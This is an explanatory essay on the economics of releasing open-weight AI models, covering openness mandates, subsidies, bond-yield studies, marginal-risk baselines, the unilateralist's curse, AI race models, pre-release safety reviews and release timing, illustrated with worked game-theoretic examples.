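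When k is 0.26 in the illustration, the mandate raises openness only from 1.41 to 1.5, while the fee rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer's effort in the first period falls from 5.4 to 3.1. In the second period, the deployer switches to the entrant and increases its effort slightly, from 13.6 to 14.1. Total welfare falls from 158.7 to 154.2. The paper calls this outcome an openness trap.

In this illustration, the trap occurs only when k is between 0.257 and 0.267, and the loss is at most about 15. When k is 0.21 and the incumbent would have chosen Defend, the mandate raises welfare from about 58 to 154. The result is a good reason to ask how prices will respond to an openness rule, but a weak argument against such rules in general. If the rule required developers to publish weights, competition from other hosts would probably also limit how far the fee could rise.

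In an extension, the trap can disappear because some of what the deployer learns from the incumbent's model also helps it adapt the entrant's. This makes the deployer harder to keep, so the incumbent has less reason to choose Dominate. It also improves the outcome under the mandate, because the deployer keeps some of its experience when it switches. In the illustration, the trap disappears once the learning coefficient for the entrant's model reaches about 0.005, less than a fiftieth of the coefficient for the incumbent's model in the range where the trap occurs. The incumbent no longer chooses Dominate once the entrant's coefficient reaches about 0.018.

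The trap also depends on how much of the published material a customer can reuse with another model. In Xu and colleagues' model, the trap disappears once the spillover falls to two-thirds of its original strength. The incumbent may still restrict openness at that point, so restricted openness alone doesn't show that a mandate would do harm.

The result changes again if the entrant must pay to enter the market. A small entry cost makes the trap more likely, because the mandate brings in an entrant that would otherwise have stayed out, and society bears the cost of its entry. If the entry cost is larger, the incumbent can restrict openness just enough to make entry unprofitable and then charge the high fee in both periods. In the illustration, a mandate that prevents this raises welfare.

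No one has measured how much experience with one model carries over to another. The paper cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that investment in prompts, safeguards and automated workflows can make switching models more expensive. It also cites LlamaFactory, a free fine-tuning program that works with more than 100 language models, as evidence that companies can reuse much of the software they use to adapt one model when they adapt another. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment that would randomly assign teams different amounts of practice with one model and compare what it cost them to adapt that model and a rival's to the same standard.

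### Mergers and subsidies

The paper also considers a merger between the incumbent and the deployer. The merged firm pays no licence fee internally. It opens its model fully because, in the basic version, it has committed to using that model and has no separate deployer to lose to an entrant. It adapts the model more heavily in the first period, but can no longer switch to an entrant whose model may be cheaper to adapt.

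With the illustrative values above, the merger raises the two firms' joint profit if k exceeds about 0.12, but raises total welfare only if k exceeds about 0.18. Between those values, the firms would want to merge even though it would lower total welfare. If the merged firm may use the entrant's model for some of its work, any welfare loss from the merger is smaller.

A subsidy for using AI models can backfire much as the mandate can. Suppose the government pays the deployer part of the fee for each unit of use. The extra use makes a high fee more profitable for the incumbent, which may therefore switch from Dominate to Defend. In the paper's example, the low fee is 0.8 and the subsidy is 0.5. If k is between 0.180 and 0.187, the incumbent raises its fee to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. The model also becomes less open, and welfare falls even before counting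 what the government spent.

A small subsidy can also make an incumbent switch from Defend to Harvest. When it does, both developers, the deployer and the users gain, though the paper doesn't show that these gains exceed the cost to the government.

### Older models of free software

Economists studied similar choices long before companies began to publish model weights. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Windows, which Microsoft sells for profit, and Linux, a free operating system that anyone may modify. New users arrive in every period and choose one of the two. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because users report faults and other companies write compatible programs. The model gives each Linux user extra weight, assuming that open projects learn faster from their users.

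Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat question whether a free system that improves faster with use will win in the end. Windows starts with more users than Linux, and Microsoft can cut its price to keep them, which also prevents them from helping to improve Linux. Dominate relies on similar reasoning, since the incumbent accepts a lower price now in return for experience that will protect its position later. In the Linux model, however, users' experience improves the product itself, whereas in the model of Xu and colleagues it stays with the deployer.

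The 2006 model assumes that Linux is free and open, so it can't explain why a firm would choose openness. *Mixed Source* (Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes, 2011) models a firm that sells software and related services in competition with a free open-source product, and lets the firm decide which parts of its software to open. Users can improve the open parts, which makes the whole product better, but others may then use those parts without paying.

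In a working-paper version, Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes (2009) found that when profit-making firms compete, those with lower-quality products are generally more inclined to open some of their technology. The race for relative position gives a similar result for trailing firms, so the pattern doesn't depend on that model's particular payoffs. Casadesus-Masanell and Llanes also found that two firms with products of similar quality choose different business models. In the two-firm example, equal firms make the same choice, except in the variant where joint publication gives each of them only 0.5. The software result makes that variant seem more plausible, because firms that sell nearly identical products have a reason to set themselves apart.

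Developers may gain less from community improvements when they publish weights than when they publish code. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can send the correction back to the project, but a company that fine-tunes a published model often keeps the result, and the original developer can't simply merge it into its next model. Developers also can't easily publish part of a set of weights, as they can with code. The nearest equivalent is probably to publish a smaller model and keep the best one closed.

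### Giving away what helps to sell something else

A firm may also publish a model because it earns its money from a complementary product. Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with printers and ink. A company that sells computing services can gain from free models because people need computing power to run them.

Suppose, for illustration, that a firm charges each customer 2 for its model and makes a profit of 3 on the computing that each customer buys. With ten customers, it earns 50. If it gives the model away and the number of customers rises to eighteen, it earns 54 from computing alone. But if six of the eighteen rent their computing from a competitor, it earns only 36. Giving the model away pays only if it attracts enough new customers and most of them buy their computing from the firm.

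This argument fits several publishers fairly well. Alibaba and Amazon sell cloud computing, and Xu and colleagues note that IBM publishes its Granite models while charging for access to them on its own platform. Nvidia makes the chips on which most models run, so it can benefit whichever company hosts them. The argument works less well for laboratories whose main product is the model, because they have little else to sell. That may be one reason OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed.

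In the race model, this extra revenue would have to count as part of the community gain, even though it doesn't come from a community or improve the publisher's model. Two firms with equally good models could then make opposite choices because one of them owns a cloud business.

### What bond prices reveal

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, by Daniel Björkegren, looks for the economic effects of openness in financial markets. It covers 47 model releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open-weight and 24 closed. The January 2026 version measures how yields on US government bonds, the returns that investors earn on them, moved from fifteen trading days before each release to fifteen days after it. It allows for the general trend in yields and for releases that came close together.

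Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The effect across all releases combined was close to zero. The gap between open and closed releases is the firmest finding. It persisted with different window lengths, although it sometimes lost statistical significance when a few releases were left out. The rise around open releases is less certain, because in several tests it was hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in yields.

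Björkegren also checked whether the result could arise because open models lag behind the best models or because many of them are Chinese. He found no comparable split by performance, by distance from the best model at the time, or between Chinese and other open models.

An increase in long-term interest rates around open releases is hard to interpret. Rates should rise if people expect to be much richer, since they then have less need to save. They should also rise if people think a catastrophe is more likely, since they may not live to spend their savings. An increase could also mean that investors expect many more companies to borrow money for AI projects when they can run the models themselves.

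The study also assumes that the timing of releases is unrelated to other news that moves bond yields. This may not hold if developers time their releases in response to one another. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, for example, and the sample contains both. The windows around the two releases overlap almost completely, so Björkegren's method can separate their effects only by assuming that they are additive.

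Even if investors did react to openness, their reaction would be weak evidence of why firms publish. Government bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, whereas a developer's managers care mainly about their own company. Share prices would be more informative, but Björkegren's results for technology companies are too imprecise to support a conclusion. Firms' behaviour is ambiguous too. Xu and colleagues point out that a developer that charges low fees, shares useful resources and keeps its customers may be following Dominate, but it may also just have a better model, stronger marketing or a complementary product to sell.

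### The missing harm

Xu and colleagues do not model safety harm. Their welfare measure counts profits and benefits to users, and they say a full assessment of an openness rule would have to include safety. The two software models cover prices, quality and market share, and were not designed to study danger to the public.

Adding harm from hazardous releases to the analysis could reverse the paper's conclusions about mandates. When k is 0.21 in the illustration, compulsory openness raises welfare by about 96 units. Suppose the mandate makes public the weights of an AI model that would otherwise have stayed private, and the AI model has a 0.25 probability of being hazardous, as in the two-firm example. The mandate would then lower expected welfare if a hazardous release did more than about 385 of damage, in the same units. None of these game-theoretic models includes a way to estimate that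 damage.

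## How one release changes the harm and the race for everyone

In the two-firm example, a firm gains 1 by publishing, and each model has a 0.25 probability of being hazardous. Suppose, for illustration, that a hazardous release does 40 units of damage, and that the publisher bears 5% of it through lawsuits, lost customers and a worse reputation. The expected damage is 10, but the publisher expects to bear only 0.5, so it publishes. It would withhold the model only if a hazardous release did more than 80 units of damage. If it bore the whole loss, that threshold would be 4.

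This externality is the basic reason to expect too much release, but publishers also ignore benefits to outsiders. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list several: outside researchers can audit an open-weight model, defenders can run it on their own systems, and communities can adapt it to languages that its developer neglected. If such benefits came to 12 in the illustration, the release would be worth making despite the expected damage of 10. Private choices produce too much release only when the harm to outsiders exceeds the combined benefit to outsiders and the publisher.

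### When a second release adds little

A firm may also care about harm for its own sake. Its best choice then depends on what is already public, because releasing a dangerous model adds little harm once a comparable one is available.

Suppose each firm counts a loss of 8 if at least one hazardous model is public, whoever published it, and the two models are similar enough that if one is hazardous, the other has a 0.75 chance of being hazardous too. After one release, the chance of a public hazard is 0.25 and the expected loss is 2. After two, the chance is 0.3125 and the expected loss is 2.5. The next table subtracts these losses from the original payoffs.

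| Illustrative payoffs | B holds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets -1, B gets 3 |
| A publishes | A gets 3, B gets -1 | A gets -0.5, B gets -0.5 |

If B holds, A does better by holding (4) than by publishing (3). If B publishes, A does better by publishing (-0.5) than by holding (-1). There are therefore two Nash equilibria, one in which both firms hold and one in which both publish, and both firms much prefer the first. Both outcomes are equilibria because the commercial gain from publishing (1) is less than the harm added by the first release (2) but more than the harm added by the second (0.5).

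Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither firm gains by breaking a mutual promise to hold if it expects the other to keep it. A should hold unless it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to publish. With more rivals, the threshold for each one is lower. If A had nine rivals, and every release after the first added 0.5, A should publish once it thought each rival had an independent chance of publishing above about 11.5%, since at least one of them would then probably publish.

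Because a release cannot be undone, the firms are also more likely to end up in the worse equilibrium, in which they publish their models. A single release or leak can move them from holding to publishing, but they cannot go back to holding the same models.

Both equilibria exist only for some payoffs. If the two hazards were independent, the second release would add 1.5, and A would hold even after B had published. If each firm counted a loss of less than 4 for a public hazard, even the first release would be worth making, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes the bad equilibrium in words, warning that if companies consider the systems they expect from competitors when they assess their own risks, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

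### The dispute over the baseline

Marginal harm is the difference between the risk with open models and the risk without them, so it depends on the baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) set out a six-step method for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. The assessor specifies the threat, estimates the existing risk and the existing defences without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, judges how hard it would be to defend against, and states the uncertainties. For the misuse risks it examined, the first paper found a low marginal risk in one case and a considerable one in another. It acknowledged that the method cannot determine whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

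Tse and colleagues recommend a similar test. In their view, a release that only replicates what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds minimal risk, while one that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing. One of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, develops the open-weight GLM models and so has a commercial interest in how such tests work. Still, the framework is demanding. Because outsiders can retrain an open model, Tse and colleagues ask testers to find the most dangerous capability that a well-resourced group could extract, not just what the model does as released.

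The main disagreement is about which models the baseline should include. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers are inconsistent about which one they use.

Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than 3 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack. Five successive releases that add 2 points each would all pass if assessors compared each with the latest public model, yet together they would add 10 points. If assessors used a pre-AI baseline instead, the second release would fail because it would bring the total to 4 points. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this build-up a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable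 Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons with earlier open-weight releases as a slippery slope, in part because such releases are irreversible.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of an attack without language models, largely from historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much the models add. This pre-AI baseline doesn't shift as new models are released, but the method doesn't isolate what one more release would change.

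*marginal risk is bs*, a post on LessWrong, objects to judging releases by their marginal risk. It argues that a developer can pass any marginal test by taking smaller steps, and that if ten developers each raise the risk by 1% a month, the total rises by about 10% a month. The post compares them to a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses carelessly and excuses itself because another laboratory is just as careless. Williams and colleagues note that biosecurity researchers occasionally reason this way when several laboratories already work with a virus, but under strict oversight.

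A commenter on the post argued that later developers add less risk. In the commenter's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and the first such system has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The overall risk is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third adds less than three points. The post's author agreed that this kind of overlap matters and added that similar technology makes the developers' risks correlated, which also reduces the risk each one adds.

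Both sides have a point, because an estimate of small marginal harm can be correct and still be a poor guide to policy. In the table above, once both firms have published, each can truthfully say that its own release added only 0.5 to the expected loss. Those figures sum to 1, but the expected loss from both releases is 2.5, so the other 1.5 appears in neither firm's assessment. A post-AI baseline can help one firm measure the effect of its own decision, but a government deciding whether to let both publish needs the total.

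A second release can also add more harm than it seems to. Williams and colleagues note that some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users, and that people can combine two models to do things neither could do alone. A company may also overestimate a competitor's model and wrongly conclude that its own adds no harm. The same errors matter for closed models, since several companies' policies let them relax safeguards in response to what competitors do.

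### The unilateralist's curse

In the models so far, the firms agree about how dangerous a release would be. If they disagree, the most optimistic firm decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study a group of agents who each want to take an action only if it is good for the world. None of them knows the action's true value, so each estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is positive.

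Suppose the action is in fact harmful, and each of N agents has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. Then

probability that at least one acts = 1 - (1 - p)ᴺ.

If ten laboratories each have an independent 0.1 probability of making this mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 - 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance is 41% with five laboratories and 88% with twenty.

In this calculation, publication depends on the laboratories' highest estimate, which tends to be too high even though no laboratory is selfish and their estimates may be right on average. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win it. Excessive caution does less damage, because if a release is beneficial and a few laboratories wrongly hold back, another will publish.

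The formula assumes the errors are independent. Laboratories read much of the same research and use similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. If all ten always made the same judgement, the chance of a mistaken release would stay at 10%. If they shared a judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 38%. The formula also assumes that any of the ten could publish an equivalent model, which is less realistic when one laboratory is far ahead.

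Bostrom and colleagues propose that agents in this position become less willing to act alone, enough to remove the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this. One is to share evidence and reasoning, which laboratories could do, although it takes time, may spread dangerous information, and may not end the disagreement.

A laboratory that cannot consult the others could instead require a higher estimate before it publishes. It should ask how good the release would be if every other laboratory opposed it, because its own decision changes the outcome only in that case. In the paper's numerical example, true values and errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, but each of two agents should require at least 0.54, and each of four at least 1.

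The remaining option is to defer to a law, an institution or a vote. If ten laboratories make independent errors, the chance that at least six wrongly favour publication is about 0.015%. But a vote cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares, so the chance is still about 5% in the illustration with half-shared judgements. Requiring unanimity could instead block beneficial releases. If each laboratory had a 0.1 probability of wrongly objecting to such a release, there would be a 65% chance that at least one laboratory would block it.

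Scientists have managed such restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. But open-weight developers work under several governments, so a national rule may leave the decision to the most permissive country. It's also unclear who should vote. The laboratories that could publish a frontier model are the ones that chose to build it, and a vote among them would exclude most of the people a hazard could harm.

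A more basic objection is that acting alone has often turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have opposed it. They concede that history does not clearly support their principle, but suggest that people in the past may have been too reluctant to defy authority, so the curse partly offset that bias. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their concession to defend unilateral action.

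Another bias may offset the curse for open weights, depending on the laboratory. In the race model of Mladenovic and colleagues, the leader has a reason to hold its weights back, which would counteract excessive optimism about safety. But a trailing laboratory has a reason to publish, which would make the problem worse.

### How openness affects safety in a race

Publishing a model may also change how carefully rivals build the next one. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c - s wins, so a team can improve its chances of winning by choosing a lower s. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a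 disaster, and 1 - e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance when es/μ = 1/n, so

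s = μ/(en),

up to the maximum of 1.

If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, so the second team will cut its safety as far as necessary to overtake, provided it keeps some chance of success. To stay ahead, the leader must reduce its own safety level to the size of its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

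The table applies the paper's formulas to illustrative values, with e = 1 throughout.

| Illustrative probability of disaster | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know no capabilities | 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Each team knows only its own | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Teams know all capabilities | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Knowing more about capabilities generally makes the race more dangerous in this model, but when μ and e are both low, learning the other team's capability can reduce the danger. For two teams with both values at 0.5, the probability of disaster is 0.50 if neither team knows even its own capability, 0.78 if each knows only its own, and 0.67 if each also knows the other's.

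Publishing weights probably matters more because spillovers make competitors more equal than because it informs rivals. Rivals can already test a closed model through its developer's service, and neither an open nor a closed release reveals what a laboratory is keeping back. The 2013 model doesn't include publication, but one can represent the equalizing effect by reducing μ, the range of capabilities. If publication halved μ from 2 to 1, the risk for two teams that know each other's capabilities would rise from 0.42 to 0.67.

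Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) makes a similar argument about publishing code, algorithms and scientific ideas. If everyone has the same algorithms, teams differ mainly in data and computing power, so the race becomes closer. Published weights could narrow these differences too, because they give other teams the results of the publisher's data and computing.

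A team in a close race may lose its lead if it pauses for safety work. Bostrom imagines a system that needs six months of extra work before its developers can control it. A less careful team could take the lead during that time. A safety mechanism that makes the system much slower could also put the careful team behind.

But Bostrom also argues that openness could improve safety. Outside researchers may notice dangers that a developer overlooks, and may care more about the public interest. If openness convinced teams that they would share in the benefits even if they lost, they would have less reason to put speed before safety. In the 2013 model, that would reduce enmity, e. When capabilities are public, the probability of disaster depends only on the number of teams and the ratio of μ to e. If openness halved both μ and e, the risk for two teams would stay at 0.42. Openness makes this race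 safer only if it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the gaps in capability, and no one has estimated either effect.

Bostrom suggests that openness long before the final stage of AI development may do little harm, since the information would have spread by then anyway. A developer could start open and become closed later, but keeping that option gives rivals less reason to trust that it will share the benefits.

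### Whether free models make racing less profitable

The 2013 model treats the reward for winning as fixed, but free AI models may reduce it. Suppose a single company sells a closed model that competes with free ones. Let f(x) be the daily value to a customer of a model that cost x to train. If the best free model cost x and the company's model cost y, a customer will pay at most f(y) - f(x) per day. A better free model therefore reduces the company's revenue.

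This doesn't necessarily reduce the return on training a better model. If the company upgrades to a model that cost z, its daily revenue per customer rises by f(z) - f(y), which doesn't depend on the free model. Suppose the free model is worth 2 per day, the company's current model 5, and the upgrade 8. Over 100 days, the company earns 300 per customer without the upgrade and 600 with it. If the free model were worth 4, these figures would fall to 100 and 400, but the upgrade would still add 300.

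The return on the upgrade falls if the free model is about to overtake the company's current one. For example, if the free model starts at 2 but will be worth 6 after day 40, the company earns 120 without the upgrade and then loses its customers. With the upgrade, it earns 360, so the upgrade now adds only 240. Under these simple assumptions, a better free model either leaves the incentive to race unchanged or weakens it.

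One reply is that a company may race just to stay in business. Suppose training the upgrade costs 100 per customer, and managers count the danger of advancing the frontier as another 210. If the free model stays at 2, the upgrade brings in 300, which is less than the combined 310, so they don't train it. Now suppose the free model is going to improve, and the company will fail unless it earns at least 200 after training costs. It would earn 120 without the upgrade and 260 with it. Managers who put survival first will therefore train the upgrade, even though the better free model has made it less profitable.

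This reply depends on the survival threshold. If the managers cared only about profit and danger, the improving free model would give them even less reason to upgrade. Other motives could also weaken the effect of lower profits. Founders tend to be unusually confident of success, so poor prospects may be slow to discourage them. A laboratory that wants the prestige of having the best free model may release its next one sooner when a rival publishes a strong competitor.

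The game-theoretic model also simplifies the market by assuming a single closed seller. When several companies sell similar closed models, competition already pushes prices down, so a free model removes less profit.

Governments may respond to a release differently from companies because they can want AI for military or political advantage. A government that has decided not to compete because it thinks its country is too far behind may start to invest heavily if a published model helps its researchers get close to the frontier. A trailing company would get the same technical help, but it would also expect to earn less from its next model because customers would have a free alternative. That lost income matters much less to a government seeking an advantage over other countries.

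## What changes when a model must pass a safety evaluation first

A safety review is an evaluation that a model must pass before its developer may publish the weights. Suppose a government requires one from both firms in the two-firm example. Safe models pass with probability 0.9 and hazardous ones with probability 0.2. Since each model is safe with probability 0.75,

probability of passing = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725.

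Submitting a model costs k, which covers fees, staff time and delay. (This k is unrelated to the k that measured customers' experience in the lock-in model.) A firm whose model fails can still sell it as a closed service. The numbers here are illustrative, as in the original example.

Publishing gains a firm 1 regardless of what its rival does, so submitting is worth 0.725 - k. Submitting is therefore the dominant action if k is below 0.725. In the next table, k is 0.2.

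| Illustrative expected payoffs | B holds | B submits |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1.825, B gets 4.525 |
| A submits | A gets 4.525, B gets 1.825 | A gets 2.35, B gets 2.35 |

Both firms submit, although both would do better if neither did, so the prisoner's dilemma remains. The review mainly changes which models become public. A firm's model is hazardous and still passes with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so the chance that at least one hazardous model is public falls from 0.4375 to 1 - 0.95² = 0.0975. Each firm publishes about a quarter less often than before, while its hazardous releases fall by four-fifths.

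The firms also benefit, since each now expects 2.35 instead of 2. A firm loses 0.275 because its own model may fail and pays 0.2 to submit, but it gains 0.825 because its rival's model may fail, which would reduce competition. If the submission cost k were between 0.55 and 0.725, both firms would still submit but would earn less than with no review. Above 0.725, neither would submit and each would get 4, more than at any lower cost.

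Firms that worry about harm may respond differently. In the stag hunt described earlier, each firm counted a loss of 8 if any hazardous model was public, and both could hold because a first release added 2 to the expected loss. With the review, a first submission adds only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. Submitting then has a net payoff of 0.725 - 0.2 - 0.4 = 0.125 even if the rival holds, and slightly more if the rival submits, so holding together is no longer an equilibrium. The review cuts the chance of a public hazard from 0.3125 to 0.0925 if both firms would otherwise have published, but raises it from zero to 0.0925 if both would have held, because the test makes them confident enough to submit.

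### What users lose when safe models fail

Each firm has a 0.075 chance of having a safe model that fails the review. In the earlier illustrative figures, a published model brings outsiders benefits of 12, and a hazardous one also does damage of 40. Without a review, a release is worth 12 - 10 = 2 to outsiders on average. With the review, a submission is worth 0.725 × 12 - 0.05 × 40 = 6.7 on average, which already accounts for the safe models that fail.

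The review avoids expected damage of 8 per model, but outsiders lose benefits of 0.9 from safe models that fail the review and 2.4 from hazardous models that would also have been useful. Outsiders are better off overall if a hazardous release does more than 16.5 of damage.

This calculation assumes a second open model is worth as much as the first. If users need only one, they go without an open model only when both fail the evaluation, which happens with probability 0.275², or about 0.076. Customers can still buy access to a model that fails, so failure most affects those who cannot use a closed service, such as organisations that must keep their data on their own machines.

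### The incentive to make models safer

Without a review, firms in the two-firm example gained nothing from safety work, because hazards did not affect their payoffs. With the review, a model with probability h of being hazardous passes with probability 0.9 - 0.7h. Cutting h from 0.25 to 0.15 raises the pass rate by 0.07, to 0.795. Passing is worth 1, so a firm would spend up to 0.07 on this improvement.

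The improvement is worth far more to outsiders than to the firm that makes it. With the benefits and damage above, it prevents 0.8 in expected damage and adds 0.84 in benefits. But the rival loses 0.21, because the improved model is more likely to reach the market. If both firms make the improvement, each gains 0.07 from its own work and loses 0.21 from the other's. Both would therefore be better off if they agreed to neglect safety, so the review encourages safety work only if they can't make such an agreement.

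A review can also weaken an existing incentive. Suppose, as in an earlier illustration, that a publisher bears 5% of the damage from its hazardous model, or 2 out of 40. Without a review, the same cut in h saves the publisher 0.2. With a review, the publisher saves only 0.04 in damage, because the review blocks most hazardous models, and gains 0.07 from the higher pass rate, so the incentive falls to 0.11. In this example, a review strengthens the incentive only if the publisher would otherwise bear less than about 2.2% of the damage (0.875 out of 40).

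### Moving first

A firm also chooses when to release, and economists first studied this kind of choice in the adoption of new technology. In *On the diffusion of new technology*, Reinganum (1981) modeled two identical firms that can each adopt a cost-saving innovation. The first to adopt takes profit from the other, but adoption becomes cheaper with time. Hoppe (2002) explains in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* that Reinganum's firms commit to their dates in advance. Even though the firms are identical, one then adopts early and earns more than the other, which adopts late.

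Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, removed the commitment to an adoption date. If firm A plans to adopt on the date that is best for a leader, firm B gains by moving slightly earlier, and A then gains by moving earlier still. This process, called preemption, continues until leading is no more profitable than following. They also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms may wait and adopt late together.

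Firms sometimes do better by entering second. In *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993), the product improves while firms wait. Depending on the market, the result is either a race or an equilibrium in which one firm enters early with a poor product and the other enters later with a better one and earns more. Hoppe reports later work on a similar market, in which firms race if improvement is free but prefer to go second if development is expensive enough. Hoppe also cites a study of 50 markets, which found that almost half the pioneers failed and that later entrants did better on average.

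### A model of AI release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), by Yijiashun Qi of the University of Michigan, applies a preemption model to AI releases and accounts for harm to the public. The paper is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and Qi calls it preliminary and incomplete.

In this model, two firms start developing at the same moment and each chooses a release date t. Quality rises with development time, at a diminishing rate, and the harm from a release falls as quality rises. The first firm to release takes a larger share of the market for good. Each firm earns

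e^(-rt) × value of the model at t × market share,

where r is the rate at which the firm discounts later income.

In Qi's main illustration, quality is 1 - e^(-t), value equals quality, harm is (1 - quality)^2, and r is 0.1. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. If they release together, each gets half. If r is an annual rate, t is in years.

A firm with no rival would release once the proportional growth rate of quality falls to the discount rate. In the illustration, this happens after 2.40 years, when quality is 0.91. With two firms, neither can wait that long, because its rival could release a day earlier and take 70% of the market. Competition brings the release forward to 0.38 years, when quality is only 0.32. At that point, 70% of the market with the poorer model and 30% with the model a firm could release at 2.40 years are each worth about 0.215.

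The best release date for society is 2.64 years. Firms release too early because they try to preempt each other and because they ignore harm. In this illustration, preemption causes nearly all the loss. If both firms released at 2.40 years while still ignoring harm, total welfare would be 0.702, against a maximum of 0.705.

In equilibrium, one firm must release early and the other late, as in Fudenberg and Tirole's model. Qi states that both release at time 0.38, but a firm that released then alongside its rival would earn 0.153, and it could earn 0.215 by waiting until 2.40. Qi's own worked example describes a follower that waits. Qi also cites a cluster of releases in November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched models within a fortnight, as confirmation of simultaneous release, but under the corrected equilibrium the cluster is evidence against Qi's model.

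The permanent 70% share is also a strong assumption. In Qi's model, a firm that releases one day before its rival gets the same share as one that releases two years before. In the adoption models, a leader earns extra profit only until its rival adopts, so a one-day lead is worth very little. A permanent share seems particularly doubtful for open weights, since customers can download a better model when it appears. If the first firm got 60% instead, the first release would come at 0.72 years.

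### Four ways to slow the race

Qi compares a minimum quality standard, a tax on harm, binding promises by firms, and a compulsory waiting period. The table gives the results in Qi's illustration. The last column corrects the equilibrium and the effect of the waiting period.

| Illustrative values | Quality of first model | Welfare, Qi's figures | Welfare, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.32 | -0.59 | 0.06 |
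| Waiting period of 0.19 years | 0.17 (corrected: 0.32) | -1.14 | 0.06 |
| Tax on harm | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| Binding promises | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum standard | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A minimum standard of 0.93 forbids any release before 2.64 years. By then, waiting longer would lose a firm more in discounted income than it would gain from higher quality, so both firms release as soon as the standard allows. Neither can preempt the other, because releasing earlier is illegal. Each firm earns about 0.357, two-thirds more than in the race, so a rule that binds both firms can benefit them both, as in the two-firm example.

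The tax makes a careless release more expensive, but the first firm still gets 70% of the market, so firms continue to race. The tax delays the first release only to 0.78 years. In Qi's formula, each firm's tax also shrinks with its market share, so two equal firms each pay for only half the harm they do.

Binding promises to wait until 2.40 work almost as well as the standard, but Qi assumes that firms cannot break them. Promises without a penalty change nothing. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped a commitment to pause if safety measures lagged. Qi cites this as a sign that competition leads firms to abandon such promises.

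### Why a fixed waiting period may or may not lower quality

Under a compulsory waiting period, a firm announces that its model is finished and then waits before releasing it. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, just as a drug company can't reformulate a medicine while a regulator reviews it, and argues that firms will respond by announcing earlier. With a wait of 0.19 years, or about ten weeks, they would still release at 0.38 years but would stop developing the model at 0.19 years, when its quality is only 0.17.

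Qi's equations don't support the result that the ten-week wait lowers quality. The wait delays the leader's and the follower's income equally, so it reduces both in the same proportion and doesn't change the date at which leading and following pay the same. The first firm still announces at 0.38 and releases the same model ten weeks later.

If firms may instead keep improving their models while they wait, only the release date matters to them. The first firm would announce ten weeks earlier and still release at 0.38 years, so the wait would not raise quality, contrary to Qi's claim that it always would in this case. A wait of more than 0.38 years would raise quality, much like a minimum standard, because it would force every firm to develop for at least that long.

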